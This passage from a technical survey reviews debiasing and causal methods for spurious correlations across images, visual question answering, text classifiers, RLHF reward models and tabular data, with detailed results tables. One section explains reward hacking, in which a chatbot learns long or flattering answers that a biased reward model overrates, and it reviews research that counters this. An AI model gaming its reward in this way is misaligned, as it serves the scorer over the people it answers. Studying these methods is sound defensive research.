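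A bad first stage can also make the method fail. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the first model in JTT may overfit the training data, leaving few or no errors to upweight, and that incorrect groups can prevent EIIL from learning an invariant model.

LfF and JTT are causal at most in their motivation. The aim of ignoring the background comes from causal reasoning, but the procedures rely on the observation that networks learn misleading features first when these are easier to learn. Neither method uses a causal graph or has a theorem showing that its final model depends only on stable features.

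### Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

If the groups are known, drawing training images from each group equally often is much simpler than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues included this as a baseline and tuned all methods with a similar search over settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
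| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

Balancing achieves more than 85% of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy on both datasets. On Waterbirds, balancing has higher average accuracy (95.1% compared with 93.5%), but its worst-group accuracy is 3.4 points lower, about twice the standard error of the difference. Group DRO has a clearer advantage on a language task, where balancing does worse than ERM.

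*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that balancing performs nearly as well as more complicated methods. Waterbirds is a favourable case because it fits the causal structure in which Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing works. Its backgrounds depend only on each bird's assigned group, and pasting a bird onto a background does not change the bird.

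Giving the four groups in Waterbirds equal total weight reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 650, and the 56 images in the smallest group then carry a quarter of the weight. This small sample is still enough, which suggests that the network does not have to learn what waterbirds look like from those 56 images alone.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) tested this explanation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They kept the features of a network trained with ERM and refitted only the last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, on data without the spurious correlation. The refitted network had good worst-group accuracy, so the original must have already learned the stable features but given too much weight to the spurious ones.

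*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) used a related approach, training the features on one part of the data and the classification layer on another. Separate data matters because a network that has memorised its training images makes almost no errors on them, leaving the new layer little to correct. The method adds only one setting, the size of the two parts. It compared favourably with group DRO and JTT on image and text tasks, both with group labels for all training data and with group labels only for validation data.

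These results are relevant to the large pretrained vision models of 2025 and 2026, which start with far richer features than a network trained on one dataset. Suppose that a last layer combines a bird feature and a background feature, that both types of bird are equally common, and that the features err independently. If the background feature is 95% accurate and the bird feature only 90%, the most accurate rule follows the background whenever the two disagree. If a better pretrained model raises the bird feature's accuracy to 99%, the most accurate rule follows the bird. Broader pretraining can therefore remove much of the problem without any debiasing, but only where it makes the stable feature more reliable than the spurious one. If labels are noisy or the object is hard to see, the correlation in the new training data still influences the last layer, and correcting it requires balanced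 data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared a broad range of existing methods in *Change is Hard* (2023) and found that they improve accuracy on subgroups only for some kinds of shift. Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST all represent the kind that debiasing methods were designed for, where the training data contain a strong correlation with a few exceptions.

### Which correlation is spurious?

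Methods that need no group labels for training face a logical limit as well as a practical one, because pooled data do not determine which feature will stay reliable at test time. Suppose two users receive the same pooled Colored MNIST images, in which shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. In the first user's test data, colour is right only 10% of the time and shape is as reliable as before. In the second user's test data, shape is right only 10% of the time and colour is as reliable as before. When shape and colour disagree, the first user's model should follow shape and the second user's should follow colour. But an algorithm that receives only the pooled images and labels gives both users the same model, or chooses between models at random. More data of the same kind would not help, because both users' training distributions are identical.

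Arjovsky (2019) states in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that the problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Each method therefore adds something not in the images and labels.

| Method | What it adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, balancing | The group of every training image | Statistical guarantee for new mixtures of the same groups |
| Last-layer retraining | A set of balanced or group-labelled images | Evidence that ERM learns the stable features |
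| IRM | Environments between which only the spurious correlations vary | Causal theorem for linear representations |
| EIIL | A reference model that relies on the spurious feature | Causal motivation from IRM |
| LfF, JTT | The assumption that spurious features are easier to learn | Observations of how networks learn |

When the last assumption fails, upweighting errors can introduce the bias it was meant to remove. Suppose only 5% of the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped, so that shape predicts the label 95% of the time and colour 85%. The first model in JTT learns shape, and its errors are the images with flipped labels. Repeating these 19 times makes shape correct for only half of the weighted data, while colour is still correct for 85%. The final model then follows colour and is right on 10% of the test images, whereas plain ERM would have been right on 95%. EIIL failed in the same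 range of label noise. A validation set with group labels would reveal the mistake, which helps to explain why Liu and colleagues found it essential. The researcher uses those labels to decide which correlation to remove, so JTT still needs human judgement about the groups, though for fewer images.

Environment labels alone are also not enough to identify stable relations. If a researcher splits a dataset at random, the halves have the same distribution, so comparing them gives no information about stability. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can make a stable relation look unstable, as Arjovsky and colleagues warn. Kamath and colleagues show that a few environments are generally too few to identify the predictors that are invariant across a wider range, unless those environments meet further conditions.

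Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, address the related difficulty that the right kind of invariance, like the right fairness criterion, depends on the causal structure. They consider three conditions on the representation that take the form of fairness criteria, with the environment in place of the protected attribute. The right condition corresponds to equalised odds if the outcome causes the inputs, group sufficiency (as in IRM) in a second structure, and demographic parity in a third.

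Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gradually puts more weight on the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. They prove that this identifies the right causal structure if the training environments vary enough in the inputs, in the inputs given the outcome, and in the outcome given the inputs. Users no longer have to choose a causal structure, but they still need environment labels, and they need more varied data. Behnam and Wang report better results than methods with a fixed condition on Colored MNIST, and the best accuracy on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, another set of image styles.

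However, Colored MNIST cannot show whether the method chose the right structure. Digit shapes, label frequencies and the link between shape and label are the same in all its environments, so a predictor that uses only shape satisfies all three conditions. Behnam and Wang's tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data with a known causal graph are more informative, and in them the method recovered the true structure.

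## Language experiments with causal debiasing

Debiasing methods for images mostly change how a model trains. Counterfactual subtraction also corrects each prediction afterwards, by removing what the model would have predicted from only one of its inputs. In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and chooses an answer from a fixed list. This task is a good place to try the method because a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. In an early dataset, VQA v1.0, answering "tennis" to questions about sport was right about 40% of the time, and "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" about 90% of the time.

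### Subtracting what the question predicts

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, distinguish two ways in which a question affects the answer. The indirect effect runs through the image: the words "what colour" direct the model to the colour of the bananas. The direct effect bypasses the image, because the model has learned that bananas are usually yellow. To separate the two, their model has three branches, which score every candidate answer from the question (z_q), from the image (z_v) and from both together (z_k). The branches combine into

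full score = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The question-only branch resembles the biased first network in Learning from Failure, except that the researchers decide in advance which input it sees.

To measure the direct effect, Niu and colleagues replace z_v and z_k with a constant c. It is the same for every answer and represents a blind guess. The model then picks the answer with the highest value of

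log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + c + c)

Training sets c so that the two terms give about equally confident predictions. The following invented example uses a photograph of green bananas, the question "What colour are the bananas?" and c = 0.

| Answer | z_q | z_v | z_k | Full score | Question-only score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
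| Green | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| Blue | −2 | 0 | −1 | −3.05 | −2.13 | −0.92 |

The full score picks yellow, and the difference picks green.

The subtraction cancels the question's influence, but it also favours answers that are unusual for the question. Since log σ is never above zero, the image can raise yellow's score by at most 0.05 but green's by up to 0.31. If the image clearly supports yellow (z_v + z_k = 2) and barely supports green (z_v + z_k = 0.2), green still scores higher, by 0.050 to 0.042.

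Unbiased scene graph generation uses the same idea. A model describes a picture as objects and relations, such as "man riding horse", and the analyst takes each relation's score and subtracts the score it would get based on the object names alone.

Niu and colleagues tested their method on VQA-CP, a dataset in which each type of question has different answer frequencies in training and testing. The table shows percentage accuracy for one of their networks. The middle column gives the accuracy when the extra branches are used in training but dropped for testing, as in two earlier methods, RUBi and Learned-Mixin.

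| Questions | Plain network | Extra branches in training only | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.1 | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| Yes/no | 41.4 | 74.6 | 90.6 |
| Number | 12.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Other | 41.6 | 42.0 | 45.6 |

Training with the extra branches accounts for 11 points of the 18-point gain, and the subtraction accounts for the other 7. Most of the improvement is on yes/no questions. The result also depends on representing a blind guess by equal scores for all answers. When the answer frequencies from the training data were used instead, accuracy was only 38.1%.

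### A test that random guessing can beat

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, explain why yes/no questions respond so strongly. VQA-CP groups questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigns each group to the training set or the test set. As a result, answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. If the answer to most questions of one type is "no" in training, it is mostly "yes" in the test set.

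Teney and colleagues exploited this with a program that uses neither the image nor the meaning of the question. It guesses at random, but favours answers that were rare in training for questions with the same opening words. It was right on 83% of yes/no questions and 49% of number questions, better than any published method in their comparison. On other questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, it was almost never right. They also took an ordinary trained model and blocked its top answer, which raised its yes/no accuracy from 43% to 82%.

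Common research habits hid the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set, whose answer frequencies were supposed to be unknown. They also retrained each method on VQA v2 to check that it still worked on ordinary data, but answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so inverting the frequencies makes little difference there.

Teney and colleagues examined RUBi and Learned-Mixin, which Niu and colleagues describe as special cases of their own framework, but did not test counterfactual subtraction. Niu and colleagues' results suggest that the criticism applies to subtraction too. The model in the last column of the table answered 66% of yes/no questions correctly on held-out data with the same answer frequencies as in training, compared with 91% on the test set, where those frequencies were reversed. A model that had merely stopped relying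 on answer frequencies would be unlikely to do so much better on the test set.

Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods by their results on the "other" questions. On these, subtraction scored 4.0 points higher than the plain network that Niu and colleagues retrained, but only 2.4 points higher than that network's published result. With a second network, subtraction scored 45.0%, above the retrained plain version (41.7%) but below the published one (46.1%). The evidence that subtraction improves the use of images is therefore much weaker than the overall gain suggests.

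### Penalties that match the causal graph

Experiments on text can test a more specific prediction of causal theory, that the right penalty depends on the causal graph. Veitch and colleagues compared two penalties based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The marginal penalty compares a model's predictions for texts with and without the attribute, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each outcome, which pushes the model towards equalised odds. The researchers added each penalty, at various strengths, when training BERT, an early Google language model.

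In one experiment, the model predicted the star rating of Amazon reviews, an anti-causal task for which the conditional penalty is, in theory, the right choice. The researchers planted a spurious attribute by altering common words, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx". They then switched the attribute in each test review and counted how often the prediction changed. The best rate was 1.4% with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal one. A strong marginal penalty also made predictions insensitive to the planted words, but much less accurate.

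Two further tasks used the reviews' real wording, with positive or negative sentiment as the attribute to ignore. One was to predict helpfulness votes, for which theory recommends the marginal penalty. The other was to predict whether the product is clothing, for which theory recommends the conditional penalty because the product influences the text. As a stress test, the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the recommended penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than using no penalty did.

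The recommended penalties also helped when the relationship between sentiment and helpfulness changed after training. In the training data, 70% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones counted as helpful, because the researchers set different vote thresholds for the two kinds of review. In one test set, 20% of negative reviews and 80% of positive ones counted as helpful, and a model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the marginal penalty did better on that test set but lost some accuracy on data similar to the training data.

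The last dataset, MNLI, contains a naturally occurring bias. A model must decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and they often used words such as "not" to write contradictions. The label therefore causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve results. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

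These comparisons are good evidence that the causal graph matters, because the models differed only in the penalty and its strength. But the analyst had to know the direction of causation and have a label for the attribute. The swaps also covered only adjectives on a prepared list, and writers can express sentiment in many other ways.

### A causal penalty for reward models

More recent work applies these penalties to reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and it learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Training usually assumes that

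P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. If people tended to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model may overrate length or flattery, and the language model will produce longer or more flattering answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It makes spurious correlations more harmful than they are in a classifier, because training searches for answers that the reward model overrates.

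Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, divide the answers into bins by a spurious variable such as length. To the usual loss they add

λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum covers all pairs of bins and λ sets the strength. This unconditional penalty follows from their causal graph, in which the text influences people's preferences. They also tried a conditional version that treats preferred and rejected answers separately, for practical rather than causal reasons. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, with each kind of reward model.

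| Test and measure | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery: prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contain a planted phrase | 92.7% | 19.8% | 62.6% |
| Yelp reviews: bias from mentions of price (0 is best) | 18.9 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| IMDB film reviews: average accuracy when the misleading concept is absent | 74.4% | 60.6% | 87.9% |
| Decisions about people: discrimination score when the group is only implied (0 is best) | 0.224 | 0.158 | 0.107 |

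For the flattery test, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. The share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase fell from 92.7% to 19.8%. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing it, the share of single answers with the phrase would have fallen only from 99.8% to about 97%. The true fall may be much larger, since the phrase could have disappeared entirely for some prompts and stayed for others, but this measure cannot show it. The user in the prompt template also suggests the correct answer, so the test measures a verbal habit and doesn't show whether the model would agree with a user who is wrong.

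The conditional penalty did better here, although the causal graph implies the unconditional one. The way the researchers planted the phrase may explain this. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% are the preferred, correct ones, compared with 20% of those without it. A perfect reward model that scored only correctness would therefore give higher average scores to answers with the phrase, which the unconditional penalty would discourage. The conditional penalty would not, because the model's scores would not depend on the phrase within the preferred answers or within the rejected ones. Veitch and colleagues warn that their marginal penalty removes too much if the legitimate part of a text happens to correlate with the attribute.

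In the tests with Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews, the model learned to classify sentiment from data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food or music. Neither penalty was best in every test. On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced bias but also accuracy, and a model that guessed at random would have no bias. The unconditional penalty reduced bias less and raised accuracy. On Amazon shoe reviews that did not mention style, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 88%, while the unconditional penalty left it unchanged.

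To test for length bias, Wang and colleagues compared their reward models with an ordinary one that had an explicit penalty on length. Language models trained with the causal penalties generally did better against the starting model than those trained with the length penalty. Stronger causal penalties also moved shorter answers up the reward model's ranking, as expected if the bias had shrunk. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, and penalising differences between length bins also makes the reward model less likely to score them higher for it.

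The discrimination test uses DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no questions about decisions such as whether to prioritise a patient for a kidney transplant. Each question appears in versions that state a person's age, race and gender or only hint at them. Most of the improvement with the unconditional penalty came from age, where the implicit score fell from 0.261 to 0.036, while the score for race only fell from 0.230 to 0.213. With the conditional penalty, the score for gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the general quality of the answers changed little.

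### Biases that nobody has listed

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that Wang and colleagues' penalty requires the analyst to specify each spurious variable, even though it is hard to foresee every pattern a language model might exploit. The objection is fair, because a penalty on length does nothing about an unrecorded preference for bullet points. Every test in the table measures a bias that the researchers chose before training, so the results show how well the penalty removes known biases but not whether it removes unknown ones.

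*Crome*, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reverses the burden. It requires a list of the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and no list of spurious ones. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes this list and then produces two kinds of training pair:

1. For a causal pair, it rewrites an answer so that one quality becomes better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
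2. For a neutral pair, two existing answers are matched with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to score them equally.

The loss for a neutral pair with a score difference of d is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is lowest, at 0.69, when d is zero and rises to 1.13 when d is 2. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would push the two scores apart.) If one answer is longer and more polished than the other, the reward model cannot score it higher under the unrelated question without increasing this loss. Finally, the researchers keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

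The baselines were an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data. The table shows how often, in percent, each model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test. All models in the table are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
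| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Across six combinations of language model and type of reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's. The gains were mostly in safety and reasoning. On difficult chat comparisons, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations.

A second test, reWordBench, comes closer to testing unlisted biases. It changes the wording or format of RewardBench examples in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was not trained on these changes, and it was more accurate than the baselines on 21 of the 23. But it already had much of this lead on the unaltered examples. The changes reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, so Crome was only slightly less sensitive to them.

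Crome also benefits from information about good answers in Gemini's text, which the ordinary reward model isn't trained on. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, as the writer. Crome's average was then 85.2%, still 2.6 points above RRM's, but this writer was three times the size of the model it helped to train. A better control would train the baseline on an equal number of pairs from the same writer that don't target particular qualities. Comparing versions of Crome gives better evidence about the neutral pairs, because all versions used the same writer. Every version with neutral pairs was more accurate than the one without them.

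The paper's theorem shows that the error in an idealised reward model grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. This offers limited support because the proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a quality never changes a spurious attribute. Srivastava and colleagues note that making an answer clearer can change its length.

Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, requires neither list. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part the information that makes this prediction possible. In a test similar to Wang and colleagues', the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" appeared in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones during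 training, but equally often in both during testing. The planted phrase lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

This is a large difference, but the training objective does not explain it well. The phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so the objective pushes it out of the non-causal part. Another term in the loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, which would put the phrase in the causal part, where it can affect the score. A third term, which limits how much information the causal part can hold, may explain the difference. A competing method that also limits information, but does not split the representation, lost 4.0 points.

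*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also weights training examples. It uses simple rules to edit the formatting, tone or wordiness of each preferred answer while keeping its content. If an edit greatly changes the reward model's score, or reverses which answer scores higher, that pair gets less weight in the next training step. For instance, an edit that changes the score difference by 0.4 without reversing the order reduces the weight from 1 to 0.6. Unlike stable learning, DynaCF does not try to make features independent. It protects only against the kinds of edit that the rules can make.

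On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test in which style is a poor guide to quality, the method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Each comparison has two options, so the smaller model rose from below chance to chance. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%, because an untrained reward model has not yet developed the biases that the weights are supposed to counter.

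### Demographic bias in open-ended answers

A less biased reward model is useful only if the language model trained with it also behaves better, and yes/no tests such as DiscrimEval cover only part of that behaviour. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Race or gender might matter for a medical question, for example, but not for a request to edit a letter.

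The experiments started from a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conversations without any reference to people. This model treated demographic groups alike but was not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but also increased the differences between groups, on DiscrimEval and in open-ended answers. Part of the cause was the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The training algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it cancels a bonus that all of them receive, but not a preference for, say, a warm tone with one group and a plain list with another.

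Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, one of which required the model to make nearly the same next-word predictions for both prompts in a pair. This remedy did well on the yes/no tests but much worse in open-ended answers, where the model inserted short remarks about the person's group and the two answers became less alike as they went on. The low discrimination scores from Wang and colleagues' method might therefore not carry over to ordinary conversation, although Demir and colleagues did not test that method.

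The most successful remedy compares answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers written for a man, changes the words that refer to him to refer to a woman, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. It then does the reverse and penalises any difference in average score. Because the prompt is the same for both sets of answers, any bonus for the prompt itself cancels out. Three language models acting as judges rated the model trained this way highest for consistent advice and tone, and it remained about as helpful as the model with ordinary training. Bias still grew during training with all four remedies, though more slowly than without them.

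## Tests on records from other places and years

In most of the image and text experiments, researchers planted the misleading association or chose it in advance. Tabular data on customers, houses, patients and students also contain shifts that nobody designed, because people in one age group, region or year differ in many ways from those in another.

### The developers' own tests

Kuang and colleagues tested their 2018 method on data from the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The records, from September 2015, contain 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes of an advertisement for Longchamp handbags aimed at young women. The models predicted each response from yes-or-no features such as sex, type of phone and privacy settings. Kuang and colleagues trained the models on users in their twenties and tested them on that group and three older groups.

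Among users in their twenties, the weighted model with compressed inputs predicted about as well as the unweighted models. It predicted best in all three older groups, but its errors varied more between age groups than those of the other models. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences in P(Y), the share of users in each group who liked the advertisement.

An invented example shows why P(Y) matters. Suppose 20% of younger users and 5% of older users like an advertisement, and nothing else helps predict who will like it. Even a forecast of the correct probability p has a mean squared error of p(1 − p), because each user either likes the advertisement or doesn't. The table shows the root mean squared error, the measure Kuang and colleagues used, for two forecasts.

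| Forecast | Younger users | Older users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share for each group | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 20% for everyone | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The second forecast is never better than the first, but it counts as more stable because it does worse on the group that is easier to predict.

Kuang and colleagues then resampled each age group so that likes made up 13.8% of the responses, as in the whole dataset. Their method was then more stable than the others. But the resampling uses the older users' responses, which an advertiser would not have in advance. It also changes P(Y|X). For example, keeping all the likes and half of the dislikes makes users who like the advertisement 20% of the time appear to like it 33% of the time. The resampled groups therefore have the same P(Y|X) only if, at each value of X, the resampling exactly cancels the original difference between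 age groups in the odds of a like.

Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their test on WeChat data by measuring the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen user who liked an advertisement higher than one who disliked it. The AUC therefore does not depend on the share of likes. Their weighting method, SRDO, helped most in the age groups that differed most from the training group, but the overall gain was moderate. They suggest that the 56 user features were too weakly correlated to make ordinary logistic regression perform badly.

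SRDO did better on house prices in King County, Washington. Shen and colleagues divided the houses into six periods by year of construction, trained linear models on those built from 1900 to 1919, and tested them on all six periods. SRDO did about as well as the other methods in the first two periods and much better in the last four. Yu and colleagues used a similar split to test sparse variable independence (SVI), which combines weighting with variable selection. SVI beat the earlier methods in four of the five later periods, with the widest margins in the last three.

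The houses were built over more than a century, but all were sold between May 2014 and May 2015. The test therefore covers differences between old and new houses, not changes in the housing market. It also requires extreme extrapolation, because Shen and colleagues list the year of construction among the 16 predictors. If a model's estimate of the effect of one year is off by $1,000, the error is at most about $10,000 within the training period but about $100,000 for a house built in 2010. A method could do well just by getting this one coefficient roughly right. The lasso and a related method that shrinks coefficients also clearly beat ordinary regression on these data. Shen and colleagues compared SRDO only with other linear regressions, so the result doesn't show whether it would beat a more flexible model.

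Yu and colleagues also predicted people's incomes, training on white women and testing on nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods performed similarly on women of other races. All the methods did worse on men, but SVI's accuracy fell least. Records of women alone cannot show whether men with the same education and occupation earn more. If they do, P(Y|X) differs between the sexes, and no weighting of the women's records can correct for that difference. SVI may have done better because it relied on fewer inputs.

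*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* reports the test closest to ordinary use across different places. It uses US census data for five tasks, such as predicting employment, income and travel time. The models learned from one state, either Alabama or South Carolina, and made predictions for the other 49. Averaging ten sets of weights improved every reweighting method on all five tasks. This is good evidence for averaging the weights, but the test compares reweighting methods with each other, so it cannot show that reweighting beats ordinary training when a model is used in another state.

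Fan, Xu and colleagues extended reweighting to patient survival in *Stable Cox regression for survival analysis under distribution shifts* (2024). Cox regression models the risk of death at time t as

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β·x)

where h₀ is a baseline risk shared by all patients and β measures the effect of each input. Stable Cox regression finds weights that make the inputs independent and then fits this model to the weighted patients. Fan and colleagues report that it generalised well across independent groups of patients, using both molecular and clinical data. Survival data suit the method in one respect. If patients at a second hospital all die at twice the rate, h₀ doubles but the ranking of patients by risk stays the same, so this kind of change does not distort the comparison as it did with the WeChat data. Molecular data are harder in another respect, because they often have many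 more columns than patients, and making so many inputs independent can leave a very small effective sample.

### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

The researchers who developed the methods ran all these tests. The largest test by other researchers, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), examined the idea behind the methods, that causal inputs give more reliable predictions in new settings. It used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, including 14 from TableShift, a collection of tables for studying distribution shift. Each task had records from several domains, the paper's term for environments.

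Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner to classify the features of each task:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** this larger set adds features that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

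In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups, and the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set added features such as obesity, diet and exercise. These influence the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also leads people to change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal because diabetes makes them more likely.

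| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| College Scorecard | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Childhood lead | 7 | 6 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including neural networks and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They chose settings by accuracy on validation data from the original domains, without using data from the new domain. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

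In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models with arguably causal features came second, and those with only causal features came last. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal features. It fell less with causal features only for hospital mortality, because that model predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone.

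Models based on the smallest set of features did little more than predict the more common outcome in seven of the tasks. This is unsurprising given how few features they had, for instance five of the 7,491 hospital features. Comparing all features with the arguably causal ones is fairer, and the loss of accuracy was statistically indistinguishable between those two sets in 15 of the 16 tasks. Dropping the features that were clearly not causes therefore brought no visible benefit, though it often did little harm.

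Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the original domain, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

The earlier simulation, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows how this can happen. Relying on X₂ made predictions worse there when its noise variance rose from 1 to 16. For a new noise variance w, the mean squared error is (1 + w)/4, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses only X₁, so X₂ improves the prediction when w is below 3.

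Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and four related causally motivated methods, and none of these methods improved on standard models with the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms usually found no causes in the data, and the ones they did find could be implausible. One algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more likely a result.

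Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a mistake in their classification could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost no subset significantly beat the full set. The exception was in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the feature that records which skill the question tests raised accuracy in the new domain. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception does not support selecting causal features either.

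These findings weaken the causal motivation for stable learning more than they test its algorithms, because Nastl and Hardt did not test independence-based reweighting. The stable variables that reweighting is meant to find also need not be causes. A perfect reweighting method would keep a feature that stands in for an unrecorded cause, as income stands in for treatment in the cancer example, but strict causal selection would drop it.

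### Why non-causal features helped

A theorem shows that a predictor using the causal features has the lowest possible worst-case error across all interventions on the features, however large. It assumes that the records contain all direct causes of the outcome and that the way these causes produce it stays fixed. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that ordinary tabular data meet these assumptions. Their simulations confirmed that causal features predict best only when the shift is strong.

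Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the same point in a reply to Nastl and Hardt. Their simulation generates an outcome from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is a causal feature, r contains other features and s controls how r relates to y. In training, s is 1. A model with all features did better when s stayed at 1, and a model with only x did better when s changed to −1.

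The point where the two models are equally good is easy to find for a single feature r. Let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. The model with both features has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in the new environment, while the model with only x has an error of 1 + s². The full model is better as long as s is above 0.5, so the association between r and y must lose more than half its strength before leaving out r pays off. At s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. (Because the equation computes y from r, one could also call r a cause whose effect changes. A feature that stands in for an unrecorded cause would produce the same numbers.)

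Machlanski and colleagues offer another explanation besides weak shifts. In the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage, they found that the supposedly causal features were often the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in the task about public health insurance. Many non-causal features had a nearly constant relation to the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on confounders.

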